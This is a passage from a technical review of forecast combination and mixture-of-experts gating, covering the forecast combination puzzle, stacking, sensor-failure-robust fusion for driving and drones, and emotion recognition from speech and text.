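With standard deviations of 1 and 3, the formula gives the noisy forecast a weight of −0.125. Subtracting a little of the noisy forecast cancels some of the error the two forecasts share, but this works only if the forecaster knows the correlation accurately. A mixture's weights must lie between 0 and 1, so the best weight it can give the noisy forecast is 0. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that the optimal weight falls outside this range when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 1/3 here.

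Even with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the optimal combination is less than 1% better than the better forecast alone. Good weights help almost entirely by avoiding the plain average's excessive weight on the worse forecast. At this correlation, the plain average beats the better forecast only if the other's standard deviation is less than about 1.23 times as large. Averages therefore suit forecasters of similar quality and do badly when one is much worse, as happens when an expert's input channel fails.

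### What it costs to estimate the weight

Nobody knows the true variances and correlation, so a forecaster has to estimate them from past errors. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to the error in those estimates. Its size is easier to see after rewriting the variance as

$$V(w) = V(w^*) + D\,(w-w^*)^2$$

where $D$ is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts' errors. A plain average loses $D(w^*-\tfrac12)^2$ compared with the optimum. An estimated weight $\hat w$ varies with the data. If it is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, it loses $D\,\mathrm{var}(\hat w)$. The estimated weight therefore wins only if its standard error is smaller than the distance between the optimal weight and one half.

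That distance is small for similar forecasts. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.6, the optimal weight on the more accurate forecast is 0.62, which gives a variance of 0.870 against 0.883 for the plain average. In large samples, estimating a single weight from $T$ past forecasts raises the variance by a fraction of roughly $1/T$. At that rate, the estimated weight needs about 70 past forecasts, or more than 17 years of quarterly data, to match the plain average.

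Claeskens and colleagues measured this cost in a simulation. Each simulated series depended on its own last two values. One forecast used only the latest value and the other only the value before it. They estimated the weights from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times for each setting. They also tried a simpler formula that ignores the correlation and weights each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. These are the error variances in four of their settings:

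| The two forecasts alone | Plain average | Simpler weights | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 and 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 1.56 and 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 2.78 and 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 5.26 and 2.32 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

The full formula did 3–4% worse than the plain average when the forecasts were similar, about what the $1/T$ rule predicts, and about 15% better when they were very unequal. The simpler weights were nearly as good as the best method in every row, which supports Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore the correlations when estimating weights.

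Estimating the weights can also introduce bias. The weights and the forecasts often come from the same data, which makes them correlated. A combination of unbiased forecasts can then be wrong on average. Claeskens and colleagues derive this effect, but in their simulation it was negligible compared with the extra variance.

The added error from estimating weights grows with the number of parameters. Combining ten forecasts involves nine free weights, so by the same approximation the added error is about $9/T$, or 30% with 30 past forecasts. A gate like the one in the finance study has far more parameters, though it can also learn from many stocks at once.

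### Breaks, weak tests and poor candidates

Past errors may also be a poor guide to future ones. In 2004 Hendry and Clements showed that averaging can beat estimated weights when the process being forecast shifts and every model is wrong in a different way. In the first example above, suppose the standard deviation of the forecast with a weight of 0.93 suddenly rises from 1 to 3, while the other's stays at 1.5. The old weight now gives a variance of 8.2, while the plain average gives 4.2. Re-estimating the weights from recent data would help, but estimates from a short record are noisier.

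Part of the puzzle may come from how researchers test for it. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, studied the usual two-step procedure, which fits each forecasting model separately and then fits the weights. In a simulation where the best weight was 0.25, the standard test detected an advantage over the plain average less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. Small errors in the weight barely affect accuracy, because $V(w)$ is flat near its minimum. The models' parameters add more noise, because the first step chooses them to improve each forecast alone rather than the combination. That noise can hide a real benefit from the weights. A test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that weights don't matter, though the test's weakness doesn't explain why averages often have the lower measured error.

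Frazier and colleagues recommend fitting the models and weights in one step, by minimizing the error of the combined forecast. With daily S&P 500 returns, this removed the puzzle that two-step fitting had produced for some models. One-step fitting is the same idea as joint training, which made both experts worse in the finance study. Both findings can be right, because statistical models with a few parameters are easier to fit than neural networks, and forecasts with fixed weights are always used together, while an expert has to be accurate on its own when the gate shifts weight away from a bad channel.

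Qian and colleagues add that forecasters may have two different goals. Sometimes one candidate is already about as good as any combination, and the goal is to match it without knowing which it is. In other cases the candidates hold different information, and a combination can beat them all. Matching the best of $K$ forecasts over $T$ periods adds error of at least order $\log(K)/T$. Finding the best combination adds error of order $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ when $T$ is larger than $K^2$. For 10 forecasts and 200 periods, these come to 0.012 and 0.15. The actual added error also depends on unknown constants, but the difference shows why a method designed to find the best combination can do worse when matching the best single forecast would have been enough.

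They also dispute the plain average's reputation for robustness. In one example, one forecast uses the true model and the other always predicts the historical mean. If the predictable and unpredictable parts of the outcome have equal variance, the average's squared error is 25% higher than the true model's in the long run. Published comparisons seldom include such a poor forecast, because researchers usually screen their models first. Authors may also be less likely to mention the plain average when it does badly. Similar screening would have removed a fusion predictor corrupted by a failed sensor.

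### The record in forecasting competitions

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research on combining forecasts. In Spyros Makridakis's first large forecasting competition, published in 1982 and covering 1,001 time series, the simple average beat the individual methods. In later work on GDP growth and unemployment, few other ways of combining forecasts beat the simple average.

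The M4 competition, with 100,000 series, gave a more mixed result. An equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. But FFORMA, which uses learned weights, came second overall. It computes 42 statistical features of each series and uses them to weight nine standard forecasting models, much like a gate. It could learn from the whole collection which models suit which kinds of series, whereas a central bank with one inflation series has only that series' past errors to learn from. The three best entries all learned across series.

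Combining forecasts does not always help much. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes a 2005 re-examination of the M3 forecasting competition, which found that the competition's one combination beat two of its three component methods only a little more than half the time.

### Bayesian model averaging and stacking

Many economic models forecast probabilities instead of single numbers, and statisticians have two main ways of weighting them. *Bayesian model averaging* weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, presents it as a direct consequence of Bayes' theorem:

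$$P(M_k \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(M_k)\,P(\text{data}\mid M_k)}{\sum_j P(M_j)\,P(\text{data}\mid M_j)}$$

Here $P(M_k)$ is the model's prior probability, and $P(\text{data}\mid M_k)$ is the probability of the data under that model, averaged over the prior for its parameters. Steel warns that the weights are typically quite sensitive to the priors, even in large samples.

*Stacking* makes no assumption that any model is true. It chooses the weights that would have given the best combined predictions on data the models had not seen. The usual method is to leave out one observation at a time, predict it from the rest, and find the weights that maximize

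$$\sum_i \log \sum_k w_k\, p_{k,-i}$$

where $p_{k,-i}$ is the probability that model $k$ gave to observation $i$ without having seen it. This prevents a model that has memorized its training data from getting a large weight.

Suppose two models forecast whether inflation will rise, and that half the months are calm and half are turbulent. The table shows the probability each method assigns to what happens. The last column is the geometric mean, which corresponds to the average log score.

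| | Calm months | Turbulent months | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Stacking, weights near 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Weights that depend on the month | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Model A is only slightly better overall, but its advantage compounds. After 1,000 months the data favour it by a factor of (0.90/0.88)^500, or about 76,000. Bayesian model averaging then gives A almost all the weight, although neither model is true and A does badly half the time. As Wang and colleagues explain, the method effectively becomes model selection as the data grow. Stacking keeps both models because their mixture predicts better than either alone. Letting the weights depend on the kind of month improves the result much further.

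### Weights that depend on the input

Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, developed a way to let the weights depend on the input without overfitting. The models are already fitted, and a softmax turns input-dependent scores into weights, as in a gate. Such weights can overfit because each kind of input has its own weights and less data to estimate them from. In the extreme, every input is unique, and the best-fitting weights give 1 to whichever model happened to match the one observed outcome. The finance study's gate had the same problem, because each of its training targets came from a single noisy return.

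Their solution is to pull the weights toward a common value. For input type $j$ and model $k$, the score $\alpha_{jk}$ has the prior

$$\alpha_{jk} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu_k, \sigma_k)$$

The shared mean $\mu_k$ is the model's typical score, and $\sigma_k$ sets how far the scores for individual types can differ from it. If $\sigma_k$ is zero, every input has the same weights, as in ordinary stacking. If it is very large, each type's weights depend only on its own data. Yao and colleagues estimate $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ together with the weights, so the data determine how much the weights vary.

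Suppose two models have equal weights on average, $\sigma$ is 1, and a normal approximation holds. For one type of input, the log-odds estimated from the data alone are 4 in favor of one model, which gives it a weight of 0.98. If the estimate is based on few observations and has a standard error of 2, the pooled log-odds are 4 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.8 and the weight falls to 0.69. With a standard error of 0.5, the pooled log-odds are 3.2 and the weight falls only to 0.96.

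Yao and colleagues tested hierarchical stacking on a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their drinking water. Five models predicted whether a household would be interested in switching to a neighbour's well. Without pooling, nearly all the weights were close to 0 or 1. Having a high-school education or more also had a large effect on them, though only 7% of respondents were in that category. Over 50 random splits of the data, hierarchical stacking gave the best average predictions, the best-calibrated probabilities and the best results on the hardest cases. Unpooled weights had the worst calibration and did especially badly with small training sets.

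They also combined eight models of polls for the 2016 US presidential election, with weights that varied by state. Hierarchical stacking again did best overall. Its lead was largest early in the year, when polls were scarce, and shrank as more polls made the models more accurate and more similar. In states with few polls, it did about as well as fixed stacking weights. These comparisons covered fixed weights, unpooled weights and the single best model, but not a plain average, so they don't show whether the method overcomes the forecast combination puzzle.

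Yao and colleagues also say that hierarchical stacking is unaffected by changes in how common different inputs are. If turbulent months become more frequent, the weights for those months are still right, whereas a single weight for all months would have to change. But this holds only if inputs still relate to outcomes in the same way and the training data included inputs of the same kinds. Weights also can't compensate for a weakness that all the models share. Lamirel, Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking*, combined three models and predicted the masses of held-out stars with an average error of 3.5%. About 97% of their reference stars belonged to two classes of roughly Sun-like stars, and the combination slightly underestimated cool dwarfs, which were rare in the training data.

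Hierarchical stacking differs from a mixture of experts mainly in that it fits each model separately and learns the weights from held-out predictions. The finance study's separate training also fitted each expert on its own, but it took the gate's targets from errors on the same training batches, so the gate may give too much weight to an expert that overfits. Separate fitting can also fail when the data come from a mixture of different processes, because a model fitted to all the data may not describe any of them well. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend stacking for models that already work on their own. A single-channel predictor and a fusion predictor fit that description better than weak experts that have to divide up a task.

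*Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features* (Li, Kang and Li, 2021) uses the same softmax form for time series. The weights depend on features of the recent data, and the method selects which features to use, so a forecaster can see what drives the weights. If no feature matters, the method uses fixed weights.

### Newer ways to adapt

Recent methods often start from the plain average and depart from it only as far as the data justify. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) uses a penalty that Diebold and Shin proposed in 2019, which pulls estimated weights toward equality instead of toward zero. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) interpolates between optimal and equal weights, with the data setting the balance. For two forecasts, this means using the weight

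$$w = \lambda \hat w + (1-\lambda)\tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and 30 past forecasts, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.3. The variance is then 0.879, compared with 0.883 for the plain average and 0.899 for the fully estimated weight. The gain is small and assumes the forecaster knows the best $\lambda$, which also has to be estimated from the data. Qian and colleagues reach a similar compromise by treating the plain average as one more candidate forecast, which can be given more weight when estimated weights do badly.

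*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) leaves the weights alone and adjusts the combined forecast using its past errors. If the average has recently been too low, and such errors tend to persist, the method raises the next forecast. Correcting one combined forecast requires fewer estimates than correcting each forecast separately. *The Simulacrum* (2026) addresses the shortage of data by training a neural network on simulated series to estimate the weights. Each series blends two standard time-series models in known proportions. Simulation can provide as many training examples as needed, but what the network learns is useful only if real series resemble the simulated ones.

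Online methods update the weights after each outcome. *From Many Models, One* (2025) applies them to macroeconomic forecasts and gives bounds on regret, the loss a combination accumulates beyond that of the best single forecaster. The bounds require assumptions only about the forecasters' losses, so the forecasts need not be unbiased. *From Many Models, One* also cites work by Elliott and Liao showing that, under realistic assumptions about the errors, even perfectly known optimal weights may be little better than a plain average.

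All such methods use the accuracy of past forecasts, which is harder to measure with economic data because official figures arrive late and statisticians later revise them. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* describes a gate designed for these conditions. The gate sets its weights from realized losses, but the loss on a forecast made $H$ periods ahead is known only $H$ periods later. With quarterly data and a one-year horizon, a forecaster that suddenly becomes unreliable will have issued three more forecasts before the first bad one can affect its weight.

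## Detecting objects with a camera and a laser scanner when one fails

An economic forecaster may issue several more bad forecasts before the first one counts against it. A driving system has to respond to a bad sensor faster than that, but its designers, unlike economists, can switch a sensor off during training and tell the gate which one it was. Konyul Park and three colleagues trained the gate of their driving system, MoME, this way in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*. MoME closely resembles Guo and Hauptmann's stock-return model, since its experts and its gate have separate training objectives. It differs in having an expert for each sensor as well as one for both, and in picking one expert per object instead of mixing their outputs.

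### How MoME assigns objects to experts

MoME detects vehicles, pedestrians and other objects around a car and draws a three-dimensional box around each. Its data come from nuScenes, a collection of real drives recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. MoME works in five steps.

1. One network turns the laser points into a map seen from above, with a list of numbers (features) in every cell. Another network turns each camera image into a similar grid of features.
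2. The system starts with a fixed set of *object queries*. Each query belongs to a point in space and stands for a candidate object, which may not exist.
3. For each query, the router locates the point on the laser map and in a camera image. It uses only a small window around each location, 5 by 5 cells on the map and 15 by 15 in the image grid, to compute a probability for each expert.
4. The expert with the highest probability processes the query, using the camera features, the laser features or both.
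5. A last network turns the processed query into a box, an object class and a confidence score.

Only one expert processes each query, so MoME takes 274 milliseconds per scene, compared with 270 for a similar model with a single fusion expert. Running all three experts on every query takes 310 milliseconds.

The experts share one set of weights, so a single network has learned to work from either sensor or both. They differ only in the features they receive, and the camera expert never receives laser features.

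### Training on failures with known answers

The experts train first, for 20 passes through the data with both sensors working. Every expert processes every query and has its own loss, which compares its boxes with the true ones. Training minimizes the unweighted sum of the three losses. As in the finance study, no expert learns to cancel another's error.

Park and colleagues then freeze the experts and train only the router, for two more passes. In a third of cases they delete the camera images, in another third the laser data, and in the rest nothing. When the laser data are gone, the correct answer for every query is the camera expert. When the images are gone, it is the lidar expert, and when both sensors work, it is the fusion expert. The router's loss is

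$$L = -\sum_i \log p_{i,k}$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the probability that the router gives, for query $i$, to the correct expert $k$. If it gives the correct expert 0.9, the query adds 0.11 to the loss, and if it gives only 0.1, the query adds 2.30.

These labels are certain, whereas the finance gate's targets depended on noisy returns. A dead scanner always has the same label.

However, the label records which sensor was off, which doesn't always identify the expert that would detect the object best. When both sensors work, the label is always the fusion expert, even for a distant car that returns hardly any laser points. Partial failures, such as those caused by mud or fog, have no label. The method also wouldn't transfer easily to finance, because deleting headlines would teach a gate to recognize missing news, which looks quite different from irrelevant news.

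The windows help with some partial failures. If the scanner covers only part of the circle around the car, a query outside that part has an empty laser window, just as if the whole scanner were off. The router can then treat that region the way it learned to treat the whole scene during complete failures.

### Accuracy with a sensor missing or impaired

The usual score for such detectors is *mean average precision*. A box is correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a real object of the same class. The boxes are ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, *precision* is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the average of precision over all levels of recall. Mean average precision averages this score over ten object classes and four distance limits, from 0.5 to 4 metres. A perfect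 detector scores 100.

Park and colleagues tested MoME on nuScenes-R, which simulates sensor failures on the nuScenes data. The most useful comparison is with CMT, an earlier model with a single fusion expert. CMT was also trained with randomly dropped sensors, so MoME's advantage doesn't come merely from training with missing sensors.

| Failure | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 71.2 |
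| No laser data | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Laser scan narrowed to 120° | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Only 4 laser beams | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| Laser points removed from half the objects | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| No camera images | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| Mud-like patches on the images | 65.0 | 65.6 |

MoME leads in every row, but by less than a point in four of the seven. SparseFusion, another fusion model, beat it when the images had mud-like patches, scoring 67.2, but scored zero without laser data.

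The narrowed scan gives the clearest case for separate experts. When Park and colleagues narrowed it further, to 60°, CMT scored 35.0, worse than its 38.3 with no laser data at all, presumably because the fusion expert misread the empty five-sixths of the scan. MoME scored 44.0, slightly better than its 42.5 without laser data. MoME's lead over CMT grew from 0.9 points with the full scan to 9.0 with the 60° scan.

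The local windows were essential to this result. With the scan at 120°, the router sent 62% of queries to the camera expert, close to the two thirds of the circle that had no laser data. A version whose router used features from the whole scene scored 25.7, about half the full system's score and far below CMT's. So a mixture with good experts can do much worse than a single fusion model if its router gets poor information. For the other failures in the table, the windows added at most 1.5 points.

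### Failures the router never met in training

When a whole sensor is off, we know which expert the router should choose. With the cameras off, it sent all queries to the lidar expert. With the scanner off, it sent 92% to the camera expert and the other 8% to the fusion expert, which was missing half its input. These two failures are the ones the router trained on. For the other failures, Park and colleagues report where the queries went but not which expert would have done best, so the router's accuracy on unfamiliar failures is unknown.

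One result suggests that MoME's routing of queries can be poor. With only one of the scanner's 32 laser beams left, MoME scored 30.5, which beats CMT's 25.9 but is 12 points below MoME's own score with no laser data. Sending every query to the camera expert, which doesn't use the scanner, would have scored about 42.5. The few remaining laser points probably made the scanner look as if it was working.

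MoME scored higher than CMT in difficult weather and lighting. On simulated weather that MoME hadn't trained on, it scored 67.9 in fog (CMT 66.3), 63.5 in snow (CMT 62.6) and 65.2 in sun glare (CMT 63.6). On real drives it scored 72.2 in rain (CMT 70.5) and 43.0 at night (CMT 42.8), though another fusion model reached 45.1 at night. But MoME's router sent 94% of queries to the fusion expert in clear conditions and 99% in fog, rain and darkness, so its lead in fog must come mostly from a better fusion expert and not from the router.

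Staying with fusion may be reasonable at night, when the fusion models in the comparison mostly beat the lidar-only ones. The router's choices in simulated snow are harder to defend. It sent 5% of queries to the camera expert and none to the lidar expert, even though camera-only detectors scored at most 5.7 and lidar-only detectors reached 55.9.

*Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) gives further evidence that weather and noise are a different problem from a missing sensor. It adds a stage meant to repair damaged inputs before MoME fuses them. This stage raised the score by 6.6 points in strong sunlight and by 5.5 points under crosstalk, which is interference between laser scanners, but lowered it by 0.3 points when the laser data was missing altogether. Under sunlight and crosstalk, the damaged input evidently still held useful information that MoME's experts had not extracted, and no choice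 among those experts would have recovered all of it.

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes a similar router, also trained by dropping sensors at random, but with only a camera expert alongside the fusion. The finance design has the same structure, with company figures in place of the camera. The system therefore has no fallback if the cameras fail, which makes its weather tests demanding. Simulated fog, rain, snow and glare damage both sensors, so neither expert has a clean input. Simulated night darkens only the images, but the system has no lidar expert that could use the undamaged laser data alone.

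### Why the most confident expert is a poor choice

A simpler system could skip the router, run all three experts, and keep the output with the highest confidence score. Park and colleagues tried this. With both sensors working, it scored 33.4, less than half of MoME's 71.2 and lower even than the 42.5 that MoME gets with no laser data. Oddly, its average score over the six sensor failures was higher than its score with both sensors working, at about 38.

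This happens because the experts' confidence scores are not on the same scale. Suppose the camera expert gives a score of 0.8 to boxes that are correct 50% of the time, and the fusion expert gives 0.6 to boxes that are correct 90% of the time. Choosing the box with the higher score would then mean choosing the one less likely to be correct.

A single expert's average precision can't reveal this problem, because it depends only on the order of the boxes. Halving all of an expert's scores would leave its average precision unchanged, but its boxes would then score lower than the other experts' boxes in nearly every comparison. Such mismatches are likely when experts are trained separately, because each expert's loss doesn't depend on the others' scores.

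A designer could recalibrate the scores on held-out data, so that 0.8 means correct 80% of the time for every expert. Park and colleagues don't report trying this. It would help only in conditions like those of the held-out data, because a camera expert that is right 80% of the time in clear air may be right far less often in fog at the same score. MoME's router avoids comparing scores by judging the inputs instead. But with a narrowed scan, the final list still ranks boxes from the camera expert and the fusion expert by their own scores, so some of the problem remains.

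### Removing a failed channel before fusion

Another approach is to detect the failure first and exclude the bad input from the fusion. *M3F-UAV* (Gao, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this for drones that communicate with a radio base station. The system takes four inputs: camera images, depth maps, laser scans and measurements of the radio channel between the antennas. It estimates the drone's position and predicts which of the station's narrow radio beams will work best.

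For each channel, a small classifier labels the features as normal or failed, and the system drops the failed ones. A single fusion network can handle whatever channels remain because it trained with channels missing at random. The system therefore has no separate single-channel predictor and doesn't need a separate expert for each of the 15 possible combinations.

The table shows how often the system picked the best beam, averaged over four simulated urban scenarios. It did so in 89.2% of cases when all channels were working.

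| Failed channel | Damaged input kept | Failed channel removed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 53.6% | 81.9% |
| Depth map | 52.0% | 84.7% |
| Laser scan | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| Radio measurements | 39.7% | 78.3% |

Removing the failed channel helps greatly, but the test was easy for the classifiers. They trained on fully blacked-out images and depth maps and on laser and radio data with severe noise, and the test used the same kinds of failure, one at a time. Gao and colleagues don't report how the classifiers respond to a half-covered lens or mild noise, or how often they miss failures or raise false alarms. The averages in the right-hand column are identical to those of a separate experiment in which the channel was absent, which would require the classifiers to catch practically every failure.

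False alarms matter because, on these figures, dropping working radio measurements lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points. Keeping failed ones lowers it by 38.5, so removal improves expected accuracy when the probability of failure exceeds 11/(11 + 38.5), or about 22%. A threshold of 50% is therefore too high. But if failures are rare, even a good classifier can lower average accuracy. Suppose the radio fails in 1% of cases, and the classifier catches every failure but has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Catching the failures adds 0.01 × 38.5 = 0.39 points on average, while the false alarms subtract 0.99 × 0.05 × 11 = 0.54.

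### Estimating damage in each part of the input

A yes-or-no decision about a whole channel also wastes information when only part of it is damaged. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, train a driving system to estimate the damage in every part of the input. They damage camera images in eight ways and laser scans in five, and record the damage at each pixel as a number $M$ between 0 and 1. Each sensor's network also outputs an uncertainty $V$ for every pixel, and training moves it towards a target:

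$$\log V_{\text{target}} = \log V_{\text{clean}} + \alpha M$$

Here $V_{\text{clean}}$ is the uncertainty the network gives for the undamaged version of the same input. For some outputs $\alpha$ is 3, so a completely destroyed pixel should have e³, or about 20, times its normal uncertainty. Like MoME's labels, these targets come from damage the designers caused, but they also cover partial failures.

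Tao and colleagues then freeze the two networks and train the fusion, which shrinks the features of uncertain regions and shifts weight between the sensors. Because the fusion merges features rather than predictions, it has no camera-only or lidar-only prediction to fall back on.

The system drove 36 routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. With damaged camera images, the system scored 42.6, compared with 32.1 for TransFuser, an existing fusion model. With damaged laser scans, it scored 44.9 to TransFuser's 36.4, and with both damaged, 38.2 to 24.5. Across only three runs, the scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points. The comparison doesn't include a model that drives with only the undamaged sensor, so it isn't clear that weighting a damaged sensor works better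 than switching it off.

The main test used the same 13 kinds of damage as training, on new routes. Some tests used much more severe damage than training did. For example, a blocked wedge of the laser scan caused 8% to 25% damage in training. When the damage averaged 64%, the estimated uncertainty still rose to 38 times its normal level. Tao and colleagues also covered parts of the inputs with random dots and ellipses that didn't exactly match any training fault. With about half of both inputs covered, the median error of the planned path was about 0.3 metres, compared with nearly 1.3 without weighting. This test is milder than it seems, because the simulated mud in training also consisted of ellipses.

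A shift in the camera's colours raised the uncertainty by a factor of only 1.1, even though the system had trained on such shifts. Tao and colleagues suggest that the network is insensitive to colour. The labels may also have contributed, because they rate a colour shift as at most 7% damage. With $\alpha = 3$, the target was therefore never more than 1.23 times the normal uncertainty. The designers' judgement of what counts as damage limits how well a gate trained on such labels can work.

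Mismatched scales are also a problem here. Losing the laser signal completely reduced the scanner's share of the weight by 0.47, but losing the camera signal completely reduced the camera's share by only 0.11. In another test, with 90% damage to the camera images and none to the laser scan, the camera still received slightly more attention on average (0.38) than the scanner (0.34).

### Measuring whether two sensors agree

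A fixed formula can also estimate reliability, without needing examples of failure. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (Wu, 2026) uses this approach for drones that detect vehicles with an ordinary camera and an infrared one. The method applies a Fourier transform to each camera's features, splitting them into wave patterns from coarse to fine. It then computes seven numbers that measure the strength of the coarse and fine patterns, the ratio between the two cameras' strengths, how well their patterns line up, and the overall correlation in strength.

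The measure of how well patterns line up is, apart from a small constant, the average cosine of the difference in phase, which is a wave's position within its cycle:

$$P = \mathrm{mean}\big(\cos(\phi_{\text{ordinary}} - \phi_{\text{infrared}})\big)$$

Suppose one image shifts sideways by 10 pixels. For a pattern that repeats every 40 pixels, this is a quarter of a cycle, and the cosine falls from 1 to 0. For a pattern that repeats every 400 pixels, the cosine falls only to 0.99. A drop in $P$ for fine patterns but not for coarse ones is therefore a sign of misalignment. Blur instead weakens the fine patterns themselves.

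A router uses the seven numbers and a summary of the fused features to choose two of three experts. Wu trained the system without simulated failures, apart from routine changes to brightness and colour, and then tested it on blur, low light, noise, a missing infrared image and two degrees of misalignment. The system kept 95.0% of its normal score on average, compared with 92.0% for a system whose router used only the fused features. When the infrared image was missing, the two systems kept 90.9% and 84.2%. This test is better evidence about unseen failures than the drone-radio test, because nearly all the damage was new to the system.

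Training on examples of failure still helps. When Wu added random blur and noise to the training data, the two systems kept 97.1% and 94.2%. The ordinary router therefore gained almost as much from training on some failures as it would have from using the seven numbers. The numbers became less useful when training could adjust how they are computed, and the average fell from 95.0% to 93.5%.

All of Wu's experts process the fused features, so when the infrared image is missing, none of them works from the ordinary camera alone. MoME avoids this weakness. Wu's advantage over the ordinary router was also smaller when only part of the image was degraded. It fell from 2.1 percentage points to 0.8 when blur covered only the central quarter instead of the whole image, and from 6.7 points to 1.1 when a quarter of the infrared image was missing instead of all of it.

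Some of Wu's other results are less convincing. On real images, the full system beat simple fusion by 5.2 points by day and 5.3 by night, so the gain was about the same when the ordinary camera was at a disadvantage. Wu also reports two different scores for the same system with the infrared image set to zero, 73.2 and 69.8, and does not explain the difference.

To test more directly how much the router relies on the seven numbers, Wu kept the fused features of images with no infrared signal but gave the router the numbers from undamaged daytime images. The weight of the expert meant for damaged inputs fell from 62% to 28%, and the detection score dropped by 4.2 points.

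## Recognising emotion from speech and text, and what the gate's weights measure

When the designers of a driving system switch off a sensor, they know which expert the router should choose, but in emotion recognition the right choice isn't known. A speaker's anger may show in the words, the tone of voice or a clash between the two. Annotators record only the emotion and not where it showed, so the gate has to learn its weights from the emotion labels alone.

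A weight learned this way could be a *learned preference*, meaning that giving an expert this much weight reduced the error on similar training examples. Or it could be a *measurement of quality*, which would fall whenever noise damaged the channel, even if the training data contained no such damage. Suppose a gate has learned from clean recordings that the voice helps most when people shout. If traffic then drowns out half of a shouted sentence, the rest is still loud, and the gate may keep the audio's weight high because it was never trained to lower that weight when the audio is noisy.

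### Two gates over the same kinds of expert

*A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Dutta, Balaji and Ganapathy, 2026) describes MiSTER-E, a system with a speech expert, a text expert and a fusion expert. Each expert gives every emotion a raw score, and the mixture is the weighted sum of those scores. The gate that sets the weights is a single network layer, and it receives only the scores, which are 18 numbers for three experts and six emotions. Noise in a recording can therefore affect the weights only by changing the experts' scores.

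On IEMOCAP, a collection of recorded two-person conversations, the gate on average gave most weight to the fusion expert. On MELD, a collection of scenes from the television series *Friends*, it gave most weight to the text expert. Dutta and colleagues take this to reflect how reliable the channels are in each dataset, and the experts' scores are consistent with that. Fusion beat the best single-channel expert by 2.5 points on IEMOCAP, while text slightly beat fusion on MELD. But a gate that gave every utterance in a dataset the same weights could produce the same averages, so they don't show whether the weights respond to a bad recording.

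Dutta and colleagues also point to an utterance that the mixture correctly labelled as sad although none of the experts had ranked sadness first. A plain average can do this too, although they present it as setting the gate apart from a fixed combination. If one expert scores anger 3, sadness 2.5 and neutral 0, and another scores neutral 3, sadness 2.5 and anger 0, the average is 2.5 for sadness and 1.5 for each of the others.

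*ReH-FUSE*, by Wen, Tseng and Chen (2026), uses the same three kinds of expert but weighs them in two stages. The first stage divides the weight between text and audio. The second divides it between that blend and the fusion expert. If $m$ is the text expert's share in the first stage and $f$ is the fusion expert's share in the second, the weights are

$$p_{\text{text}} = (1-f)\,m, \qquad p_{\text{audio}} = (1-f)(1-m), \qquad p_{\text{fusion}} = f$$

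For example, with $m = 0.6$ and $f = 0.7$, text gets 0.18, audio 0.12 and fusion 0.70. An ordinary one-stage gate could produce the same weights, so the two stages can only change how easily the gate learns those weights. Both stages receive the experts' scores and their internal representations of the conversation, so this gate has more information about the input than MiSTER-E's does.

### How little the gate adds to an average

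Wen and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their system and measured the effect on IEMOCAP by *weighted F1*. For each emotion, F1 combines precision and recall, counted here over utterances instead of boxes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.69. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, weighted by how often that emotion occurs. Scores here are out of 100.

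| Version of the system | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 74.94 |
| One-stage gate | 74.60 |
| Plain average of the three experts | 73.66 |
| Experts and gate trained jointly from the start | 71.34 |
| No fusion expert | 66.37 |

The gate adds 1.28 points to a plain average, and the second stage accounts for only 0.34 of them. On a test set of about 1,600 utterances, the size that Dutta and colleagues use for IEMOCAP, 1.28 points is roughly 20 utterances. Wen and colleagues also report 74.34 as the main result for the same full system, again from three runs. That differs from their other figure by an unexplained 0.60 points, almost half the gate's advantage, and they don't report the spread between runs. Economists, too, have often found a plain average hard to beat when combining forecasts. Here the gate adds so little because the fusion expert alone is right 74.4% of the time.

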